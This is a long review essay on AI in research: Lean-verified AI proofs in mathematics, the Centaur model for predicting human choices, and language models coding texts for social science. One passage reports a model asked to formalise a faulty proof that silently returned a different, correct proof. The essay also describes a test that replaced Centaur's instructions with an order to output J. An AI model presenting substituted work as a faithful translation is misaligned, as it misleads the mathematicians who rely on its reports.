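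On 6 October, OpenAI made a much larger release of 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, written by an internal model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts were credited to "OpenAI", with no human authors named. About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs. Within a day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had taken from that paper. An error can also spread between papers written by people, but a single author rarely releases hundreds of papers at once, before anyone else has tested those that the others depend on.

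OpenAI revised fourteen more manuscripts within days. Liu also reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking written proofs, found mistakes in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. He belongs to the group that developed OSVerify. He does not present the eleven preprints as a random sample, so the findings cannot establish an error rate for the whole release, but they do suggest that the problems were not limited to the three withdrawals. Mathematicians could not assess an October claim about the Yang–Mills problem, which comes from theoretical physics, because those who announced it withheld the 1,147-page proof.

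### Whether a Lean proof vouches for the written one

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in English and in Lean, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* why Lean's acceptance of the code does not guarantee that OpenAI's paper is correct.

They begin with a piece of school algebra. Let p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1. The theorem is that p(x) ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1, which is true. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of it, which claimed that

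p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

and that both factors are nonnegative for x ≥ −1. The factorisation is wrong. At x = 0 it gives −1, whereas p(0) = 1. The second claim is wrong too, since x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, in code that compiles. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation,

p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

where the square is never negative and x + 1 is nonnegative for x ≥ −1. Lean accepted this proof, and was right to. But someone who saw only that the "translation" had compiled would conclude that the original argument was sound.

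AI translation of written mathematics into a formal language, known as autoformalisation, usually runs in a loop. The system drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, submits it to Lean, and revises it until Lean accepts it, which counts as success. The loop doesn't test whether the final version still follows the original reasoning. If the written proof contains an error, the system can only finish by finding a different proof.

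Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean code. One mismatch concerns a function F on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. F has an average value of zero. The operation N takes the derivative of a function in one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ undoes it. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest size reached by F or any of its derivatives up to order r. The paper states that for every whole number m there is a constant Cₘ such that

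‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

The closest theorem in the Lean code has m + 5 in place of m + 4, so it needs one more derivative of F to control the same number of derivatives of the answer.

The difference comes from the two proofs. Both split F into waves, each with a frequency k. Undoing N means dividing each wave by a number that may be small, which can enlarge the wave by a factor of about |k|. Taking m derivatives enlarges it by up to |k|ᵐ. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴, so after both enlargements they still shrink at least as fast as 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, the sum of such terms is finite, which gives the paper's bound. The Lean proof instead uses a general lemma whose terms shrink like 1/|k|⁴, so F needs one more bounded derivative.

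This Lean theorem requires more of F than the estimate printed in the paper, so it is a weaker result and does not establish that estimate. The final theorem is unaffected because F is smooth, meaning it has derivatives of every order, including the fifth. But anyone applying the printed estimate to a function with only four derivatives would be relying on a result that the Lean code did not check.

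A second, deeper mismatch concerns how the paper bounds a term involving pressure, which is part of showing that two solutions of the equations must be the same. The paper's bound depends on a single measure of how much the solutions' velocities differ. The Lean version also involves how steeply that difference varies from place to place, so neither bound can simply replace the other. The paper relies on a theorem from the literature about certain operators, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operators. A human formaliser might well have made the same substitution, since it is sensible to choose the route that is easier to formalise, but it means that Lean checked a different argument from the one in the paper.

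Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but argue that it does not verify OpenAI's written proof. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They recommend that written proofs with Lean versions go through the same peer review as any others. They also give a theoretical argument that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This argument applies to methods meant to work for every text. A particular paper can still be checked, as their own comparison shows, though they found the work delicate and very slow.

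Anyone who wants to learn from the proof will read the English version, which may contain errors that the formal check did not cover. Such errors matter less to mathematicians who care only whether the theorem is true.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis states where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge posted about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, but no conventional paper. Hindustan Times reports that he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov had used a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

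The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. They had checked four things:

1. The formal statement is really the Riemann hypothesis. It belongs to Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
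4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it, including two that come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

This is about as strong as evidence of correctness gets for a proof that nobody has read, and the first and third checks directly address the problem in the Goldbach example. Bastounis and colleagues' objection also carries little weight here, since there was no written proof for the Lean code to misrepresent. However, mathematicians had no explanation to read. Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end, and that his summary of its parts of the argument "might make zero sense". He had at first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later called that a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*,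 gives the real figure as 60,000.

Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, soon published two shorter versions: one of about 300,000 lines, designed to be readable, and a compact one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, checked the compact version and began an account of the ideas for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November ran to 265 pages and still lacked human-readable proofs of several intermediate results.

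On the day he released the Riemann proof, Alpöge also posted a 79-page paper with Buckmaster, which claims that Navier–Stokes flows can blow up with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. The paper is much easier to read than the Riemann proof, but its result is much less certain. It comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but when Liu wrote, nobody had independently checked it, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had not released the numerical part of the proof.

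### What would show that a proof has been understood

Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the Riemann release. Brian Conrad of Stanford told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof that its author did not fully understand. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99 per cent sure that the proof was correct, but said that people had really wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Almost nobody had doubted the hypothesis, so confirming it was less valuable than explaining it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* quotes Tao as saying in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection.

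Others welcomed it. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago compared Alpöge to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and doesn't claim to have written it. "Now the work on RH can begin," he wrote. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, told Scientific American that a proof that was correct and understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone", completing a dictionary between branches of mathematics. This praise depends on work that people have yet to do. Some mathematicians reject any use of AI in their field. Liu cites M. Weinreich's case for total opposition, and the Association for Human Mathematics, founded in September. *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026) expects AI systems to keep improving and human mathematics to flourish anyway.

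Tao proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. He would regard a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. Alpöge says he could not have met this standard in November. The nine mathematicians who explained the unit-distance result presumably could. The 722 OpenAI manuscripts have no named human author to give such a talk.

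The test is practical, because mathematicians give and judge such talks all the time. It would have to include questions, since a speaker could memorise a talk that an AI system had written. Asking why a lemma needs four derivatives and not three, or what would go wrong in three dimensions, soon reveals whether the speaker can reason about the argument or only repeat it.

Tao's test may be too strict as a rule for publication, though. Dingxin Zhang's *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II* (2026) exists because Alpöge released his work before he had mastered it. A footnote in Alpöge's four-page note suggested a new way to prove Pierre Deligne's theorem Weil II, which already had three proofs. Somebody posted an AI-generated account of the argument, and Zhang, finding it badly polished, rewrote it so that others could follow. He claims no originality, but he points out that the proof adapts to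 a wider class of cases with few changes, which is better evidence of understanding than a talk would be. A compromise would be to release such proofs at once, labelled as verified but not yet understood, as Heidari and Mohseni suggest for science generally, and to keep Tao's test for journals.

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and its rules already distinguish between being certain that a proof is correct and accepting it. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and the mathematical community must generally accept it. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute has not decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and quotes its president, Martin Bridson, as saying that the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The two-year wait still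 gives people time to find out whether anyone can explain the proof.

Learning from AI proofs may also affect how varied mathematics is. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* compared AI systems' proofs with those in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid by which earlier propositions each proof cited. The AI proofs resembled one another almost twice as much as they resembled the human ones, and this held across different models. Ancient geometry is very different from current research, so the finding may not carry over. If it does, mathematicians who learn mostly from AI proofs will see fewer ways of proving a theorem. A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, they will be able to compare a human proof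 with Claude's.

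## Predicting human behaviour in psychology

Psychologists can check a prediction about behaviour against what people do, but they have no tool like Lean to certify a theory of why people do it. Deciding which theory best fits how people choose therefore takes expert judgement. So does forecasting how an experiment will turn out, which researchers do informally whenever they decide a study is worth running. Some researchers now propose delegating parts of both judgements to a language model called Centaur.

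### Predicting the next choice

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe how they built Centaur. They gathered data from 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices, and rewrote each person's session as text. In one experiment, participants repeatedly choose between two slot machines, and the text records which machine they picked and how many points they won or lost. They then fine-tuned (further trained) Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on these transcripts. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original number, to predict only the participants' choices and not the surrounding text.

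They used 90 per cent of the participants for training and kept the rest for testing. For each choice by a held-out participant, Centaur received the instructions and everything that had happened in the session so far, and gave a probability to each possible next choice. Its score was the average negative log-likelihood,

−(1/T) Σ log pₜ,

where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability that Centaur gave to the choice the person actually made on trial t. Lower scores are better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69. Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with psychologists' own models of particular tasks, including a version of prospect theory, which describes how people weigh risky gains and losses.

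| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines, when training had no three-machine tasks | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, absent from training | 1.65 | 1.92 | No suitable model |

A model would score 0.44 by giving each choice people actually made a probability of about 64 per cent, and 0.56 by giving it about 57 per cent. Centaur's lead over the psychologists' models is thus moderate on average, but Centaur did better in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues had a model to compare.

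The comparison may make Centaur look better than it is. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers typically fit traditional models to one participant and test them on that same person's later choices. Testing these models on new participants puts them at a disadvantage, because Centaur can infer a new participant's habits from the earlier choices in its prompt.

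### Altered instructions

People's choices in these experiments depend partly on their previous choices. For example, someone might keep pressing the same key. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) tested how much of Centaur's advantage came from such patterns. Centaur still beat the psychologists' models when Xie and Zhu removed all information about the task, but it did worse than those models on other tasks when the history of choices was removed.

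Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a harsher version of this test on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one task, participants learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and then deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed. They also replaced the instructions with an order to output J every time, whatever else the text contained. If Centaur had followed this instruction, its predictions would have stopped resembling people's choices.

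Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks, both when it was told to output J and when it was given no instructions. When it was given only the key presses, it beat them on two. Its predictions were significantly worse under every alteration than with the original text, so it does make some use of the context. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand instructions. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* reported that the instruction was to choose "option A" and that Centaur kept giving correct answers. The instruction was actually to output J, and the scores measured agreement with people's choices, which need not be correct.

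This test is less damaging than it looks, because the altered text still included the participant's earlier key presses, many of which were not J. A psychologist who read it would probably conclude that this participant was ignoring the order, and would predict the next key accordingly. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to make this kind of prediction. The result does show that a participant's earlier choices can outweigh the instructions. That is a serious weakness in a tool for planning new experiments, where nobody has made any choices yet and the model must rely mostly on the instructions. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that tests on four tasks do not refute the broader programme but do "shift the burden of proof".

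Other critics question whether Centaur is special. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models information about the two-step task, in which people choose a spaceship, land on a planet and ask an alien for treasure. Without training on people's choices in the task, these models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests and found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

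### Forecasting how an experiment will turn out

Binz and colleagues suggest that researchers could try out experiments on Centaur before recruiting anyone, to find the design with the largest effect or estimate how many participants they need. This requires Centaur to simulate whole sessions, with its own choices fed back into the prompt in place of a person's. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test than predicting the next choice, and report good results in three types of experiment. In one, the horizon task, people choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. Centaur's simulated participants earned 54.1 points on average, compared with 52.8 for people, and showed a similar tendency to try a machine to learn about it.

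Namazova and colleagues were less impressed. They illustrate the difference between predicting and generating behaviour using a model that usually repeats the previous choice. Suppose one of two slot machines pays out more often for 50 trials, and then the other does. A sensible person switches once, a few trials after the change. The repetition model will predict almost all of her choices, missing only the switch. But if the model plays the game itself, it may never switch, and switching is what the experiment was designed to study.

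In 32 runs of this experiment, Centaur switched only weakly on average, and in some runs it stuck with the first machine to the end. The original Llama was worse at predicting individual choices but switched more convincingly. The comparison data for this task came from a simple learning model, not from people, though earlier studies had shown that people switch within several trials.

For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues did use human data. People explore more when they have six choices left, since they have time to use what they learn, and Centaur did not reproduce this effect. This result seems to contradict Binz and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Binz and colleagues compared total points and the overall level of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues looked at how choices changed with the number of trials remaining. A simulator can match people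 on average and still miss the effect that a psychologist wants to forecast. Centaur did worse again on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in its training data. There, people must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors than people did, both by continuing to use an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

General-purpose language models can also produce forecasts. Nautilus describes how researchers reproduced human moral judgements by giving GPT-3.5 hundreds of scenarios, such as yelling at a waiter or stealing a parking space, and how others used language models to reproduce classic studies of decision-making and Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Reproducing a classic study is weak evidence that a model can forecast, because psychologists have written about these experiments for decades and the model's training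 data very probably included the results. Any comparison of language models with human experts has to deal with this problem, as Luo and colleagues did in neuroscience and Hewitt and colleagues did with survey experiments. The fairest test would use experiments that researchers have completed but not yet published, much as CASP, the blind test of protein structure prediction, uses unpublished structures.

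Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with psychologists' models, not with psychologists' forecasts, so its published scores cannot show whether an experienced researcher would have predicted the results just as well.

### Getting a theory out of a prediction

A simulator can predict behaviour well without revealing how people choose, just as AlphaFold predicts proteins' shapes without showing how they fold. Da Pelo and colleagues describe an "ascription fallacy", in which researchers see a system match human performance and then explain its output with the theory that explains human output. Binz and colleagues found that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal activity better at predicting brain scans of people doing the two-step task. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that such a match can arise because the person and the model are responding to the same task. They also found high alignment in models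 without the fine-tuning. *Centaur: A model without a theory*, by Bowers and colleagues, adds that explanation is the main goal of cognitive science and that successful prediction does not guarantee it.

Binz and colleagues agree that Centaur is not yet a theory, but they propose using it to find one. They demonstrated the method on an experiment in which people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, whose reliability they were told. Binz and colleagues first gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, another language model, and asked it to explain the choices. One explanation it gave was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert only to break ties. The team turned this into a formal model, which explained the choices better than the three strategies in the original study. It scored 181.7 on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards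 fit and penalises complexity (lower is better). Centaur scored 72.5, so the formal model was still missing a pattern in the choices.

They then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model did not, a technique called scientific regret minimisation. In one such case, the ratings from the most to the least reliable expert were:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
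| Product A | positive | negative | negative | positive |
| Product B | negative | positive | positive | positive |

Product B has more positive ratings, so the model predicted B. People chose A, which the most reliable expert had liked. The other missed cases followed the same pattern. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The revised model, which anyone can read and criticise, scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

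The researchers themselves picked out the promising explanation and decided how to repair it, so the finished theory rests on human judgement. However, they developed and scored it on data from a single experiment with fewer than 100 participants.

Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, delegated much more. Their system, AutoCog, starts with two rival theories. Language model agents design experiments to tell the theories apart, decide which one the results favour and rewrite the other. Centaur replaced human participants in all 25 cycles. The team used human participants only at the end, to test the final theories in ten experiments.

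The task was again to choose between two rated products, this time with numerical ratings. According to the better of the two final theories, people go through the ratings from most to least reliable and stop at the first one where the products differ enough. If none stands out, they weigh all the ratings together. This theory's predictions of the share of people choosing each product were typically off by about 14 percentage points, compared with 33 and 40 for the starting theories. Theories that AutoCog had found using human participants were off by about 13 points, but they came from the same ten experiments, which gave them an advantage.

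These results are encouraging, but the starting theories were easy to improve on. Both consider only which product has the higher rating and ignore the size of the difference, which discards most of the information in numerical ratings. Both final theories also recombine familiar ideas from the literature, so the agents already had a good deal of psychological knowledge to draw on. Repeating the run with a worse simulator than Centaur would show how much Centaur contributed.

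The study is also the closest thing to a reply from Centaur's creators, who had not answered Live Science's questions when it published its article. Three of them co-wrote it with others, including Younes Strittmatter, who had worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique. The researchers accept that Centaur departs from human behaviour in places, but argue that a simulator can be less accurate when used to search for theories than when used to forecast, because it only has to be right about the differences that separate one theory from another. They also chose a task that suited Centaur. It closely resembles one in the training data, and because participants get no feedback and treat each choice separately, the weaknesses that Namazova and colleagues found could not arise. They recommend switching to human participants when the rival theories start to make similar predictions or when the experiments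 move away from what Centaur was trained on.

### Cheaper screening and Crockett's objection

Simulated participants are attractive mainly because real ones are slow and expensive to recruit. AutoCog ran 50 experiments with 25 simulated participants each, which Jagadish and colleagues estimate took about 24 hours on one graphics processor. A psychologist with a long list of hypotheses could screen them this way and spend the recruitment budget on the best few. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also envisages simulating people who are hard to find, such as a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits doing a planning task.

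In *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists*, an essay in *Daedalus*, Crockett (2026) is concerned that social scientists will cede their "epistemic agency", their control over what to ask and how to judge the answers, to automated systems and the companies behind them. The companies keep their models secret and change them without warning, so a study repeated a few months later may give different results. Researchers who depend on these tools, or on funding from the firms that make them, have reasons to choose questions that suit the tools and the firms. Crockett, whose own laboratory uses machine learning, does not oppose automation as such, and recommends open models, tools built for specific tasks, disclosure of industry funding and continued support for qualitative and ethnographic research.

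Some of these criticisms do not apply to Centaur, because academics led its development and anyone can download it and keep a fixed copy. The worry about narrowing still applies. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that their data come largely from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations, and exclude experiments that cannot be put into words. If psychologists screened their ideas on Centaur, a hypothesis about how people read faces, or about a population underrepresented in the data, would be at a disadvantage.

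Screening also makes wrongly rejected hypotheses harder to catch than wrongly favoured ones. If Centaur wrongly favours a hypothesis, researchers will discover the mistake when they test it with human participants, wasting one experiment, but a wrong rejection goes unnoticed because nobody runs the study. Duede's defence of opaque systems covers only the ideas that get tested. A laboratory could estimate how much it was missing by running a random sample of the rejected experiments with real people, though this would use up part of the savings.

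## Coding texts for social research

Social scientists often study human behaviour through texts such as speeches, party manifestos, news stories, social media posts and survey answers. Before they can count anything, they have to code the texts by assigning each one to a category such as "hostile" or "populist". Traditionally, trained readers did this by hand with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for hard cases. No codebook covers every case, so coding takes expert judgement.

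A researcher might then use the labels as data in a regression, which estimates how an outcome varies with other characteristics, to find out whether one party's supporters write hostile posts more often than another's. Readers of the published paper see the regression but not the thousands of posts behind it. If a language model did the coding and nobody checked a sample, the researcher may not have read the posts either.

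### How language models took over the task

Hand coding is slow, so researchers have long used shortcuts, such as counting words from a list, training classifiers on hand-coded texts, or paying untrained people online (crowd workers) to do the labelling. A language model needs only the codebook in its prompt. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) describes such models as "instant annotators" that can classify thousands of posts in minutes.

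Early models often coded texts poorly. *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023) compared several systems with expert coders. ChatGPT had an average F1 score of 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A simpler classifier trained on experts' labels scored 0.54.

Researchers usually judge coders by how often they agree, but raw agreement can mislead when a category is rare, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Krippendorff's alpha allows for this:

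α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, describe a case in which three people coded whether texts dealt with commercial issues. Alpha was only 0.37 even though they disagreed just 10 per cent of the time, because so few texts were about commerce that chance alone would have produced disagreement about 16 per cent of the time.

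Nakamura and colleagues served as three human coders, recoding 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, and had 13 language models code the same texts. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their average alpha (a measure of agreement) was 0.61, and all the models except the oldest had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven, the humans' alpha was 0.28 and the models' was between 0.29 and 0.44. The 165 crowd workers in the study agreed with the three researchers much less than the models did.

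Nakamura and colleagues may go too far in concluding that there is little reason to prefer careful human coders on quality alone. The three coders had no training for the task and could not discuss difficult texts, so the study does not compare models with an experienced team. One of the tested models, GPT-5.5, also helped to draft the codebooks, which may have made them easier for models to follow. More importantly, a model can agree with people about as often as they agree with one another, and its coding can still lead to the wrong answer to the research question, because the effect of its errors depends on which texts it miscodes.

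### How errors distort a comparison

Suppose that 40 per cent of the posts in group A are truly hostile and 30 per cent of those in group B. A model correctly labels 85 per cent of the hostile posts as hostile and clears 90 per cent of the rest, so it wrongly labels the remaining 10 per cent as hostile. It reports:

Group A: 0.85 × 40% + 0.10 × 60% = 40%

Group B: 0.85 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 32.5%

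Group A's figure is right only because its missed posts and false alarms happen to cancel out. They do not cancel out in group B, so the measured gap between the groups is 7.5 points instead of the true 10.

The model may also make more mistakes on one group's texts than on the other's. For instance, people in group B might swear at their friends more, and the model might label this as hostile.

| Model's performance | Group A | Group B | Gap |
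|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Clears 90% of non-hostile posts in both groups | 40% | 32.5% | 7.5 points |
| Clears only 80% in group B | 40% | 39.5% | 0.5 points |
| Clears only 75% in group B | 40% | 43% | −3 points |

In the third row, the gap almost disappears even though the model still labels about 85 per cent of all posts correctly. In the last row, group B appears more hostile. The same errors can also create a gap where none exists. If 30 per cent of posts in each group were hostile, a model that performed as in the third row would produce a seven-point difference.

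Coding more posts doesn't remove the bias caused by labelling errors; it only makes the researcher more confident in the wrong number. In a simulation in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), labels were 90 per cent accurate, but the regression's 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, did so only 40 per cent of the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that even 95 per cent accuracy doesn't prevent bias if the errors are related to the variables under study.

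Different models also err in different directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes some models that are lenient, which could make an online community look safer than it is, and others that favour neutral labels, which could make the public look less polarised than it is. Switching models halfway through a project might by itself reverse the finding.

### The "LLM hacking" study

Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They had 18 language models do 37 coding tasks from 21 published studies, using several differently worded prompts, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether tweets that mention Trump are more likely to present content moderation as a problem, once with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They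 counted a conclusion from a model's labels as wrong if it differed from the one based on human labels in whether the effect was statistically significant or in the effect's direction.

The best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time and the smallest about 50 per cent, barely better than the 53 per cent from assigning labels at random. These figures give equal weight to hypotheses where the human labels showed a difference and those where they did not. With GPT-4o, one of the best models, researchers would have found a difference in 26 per cent of the cases where there was none. They would have missed 32 per cent of the real differences and reported another 4 per cent in the wrong direction.

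On some tasks, even highly accurate models, with F1 scores above 0.93, led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Results close to the threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable. When GPT-4o's labels did lead to the right conclusion, the estimated difference was within 10 per cent of the true difference in only 2.7 per cent of cases.

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean wrong conclusions that result from the choice of large language model (LLM), prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended them. A dishonest researcher could exploit these choices, as some already run many regressions until one is significant. Each task had roughly 100 combinations of model and prompt. Where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94 per cent of cases. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination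 hid it in 98 per cent of cases and reversed it in 68 per cent. Even with the choice restricted to the seven best models, a false finding was possible in about 70 per cent of cases, and a reviewer would see only a reputable model and a sensible prompt.

Researchers could manipulate human coding too, by recruiting sympathetic coders or adjusting their instructions. But hiring a new team for each attempt is expensive, whereas rewording a prompt costs almost nothing. Baumann and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers register their models and prompts in advance and report the results from all of them.

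The 31 per cent figure comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. It is also measured against the conclusions drawn from human labels, which are assumed to be correct. When a result is close to the significance threshold, changing a few labels can determine whether it is significant, so two human teams would sometimes disagree as well. Some of the 31 per cent may therefore reflect how fragile the original findings were, but not all of it does, because error rates stayed high even for results far from the threshold.

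### Correcting the model with hand-coded texts

A researcher can repair much of this damage by having experts code a random sample of the texts. The sample shows how far the model's average is from the experts', and the researcher subtracts the difference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ fⱼ − (1/n) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)

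Here f is the model's label for a text (1 for hostile, 0 for not) and y is the expert's. The first sum covers the N texts that only the model has coded, and the second covers the n texts that both have coded. In group B, when the model correctly labels only 80 per cent of the non-hostile posts, its labels give an estimate of 39.5 per cent hostile. The hand-coded sample would show that this is about 9.5 points too high, and subtracting the error brings the estimate back to about 30 per cent. Provided that the sample is random, the formula works however bad the model is, and nobody has to know why the model makes its mistakes.

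The correction costs hand labels, because the sample gives only an estimate of the model's error. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

corrected average ± 1.96 √(V₁/n + V₂/N)

where V₁ is the variance of the model's errors and V₂ the variance of its labels. Since N is usually very large, the width depends mostly on n, and halving it takes about four times as many hand-coded texts. The table applies this to the gap between the two groups, assuming that the model has coded 10,000 posts in each and again clears only 80 per cent of the non-hostile ones in group B.

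| Hand-coded posts in each group | Estimate from hand labels alone | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 ± 13 points | 10 ± 11 points |
| 500 | 10 ± 6 points | 10 ± 5 points |

Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.5 ± 1.4 points, which is wrong despite its narrow margin. The correction makes the estimate right on average, but the 20,000 machine labels add surprisingly little information beyond the experts' labels. A model that labelled 95 per cent of posts correctly in both groups, with as many missed posts as false alarms, would add more. With 500 hand-coded posts per group, it would give a margin of about 3 points.

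Egami and colleagues devised a related method called design-based supervised learning, which also works for regressions. It replaces each text's label with

ỹ = g + (R/π)(y − g)

where g is a prediction of the expert's label, based on the model's label and anything else known about the text. R is 1 if an expert coded the text and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the text was chosen for hand coding. Suppose experts code one post in 20, so π is 0.05, and g is 0.65 for a post that the expert finds not to be hostile. Its new label is 0.65 + 20 × (0 − 0.65), or −12.35. This makes no sense as a description of that post, but the post stands in for 20 similar ones, and across the whole collection the overshoots and undershoots average out.

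Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one, about misinformation, the model was 78 per cent accurate, and its estimate of how common misinformation was was biased by 9 points. Its confidence intervals almost never contained the true value. Correcting the estimate with 100 hand-coded texts removed the bias, and the intervals then contained the true value 96 per cent of the time. The typical error was also slightly smaller than with the 100 hand-coded texts alone.

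Researchers disagree about whether machine labels are worth adding once hand labels exist. Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, found that both corrections came closer on average than a small hand-coded sample to the result of coding everything by hand. Design-based supervised learning was usually the better of the two, but on one dataset it did worse than hand labels alone, for reasons they could not identify. With fewer than 200 expert labels, the corrections became unstable. Baumann and colleagues, however, found that using 1,000 hand labels and no model led to wrong conclusions about 20 per cent of the time, which was better on average than any correction they tried. The corrections prevented false findings but missed many real differences.

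These results conflict less than they appear to. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far each estimate was from the target, while Baumann and colleagues checked whether it crossed the significance threshold, and an estimate can get closer to the target without crossing that threshold. Some datasets in the LLM hacking study were also so small that 1,000 hand labels covered up to 70 per cent of the texts, which left the models little to add. The corrections are likely to be most useful when the collection of texts is very large and the model is accurate.

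### Texts that skilled readers read differently

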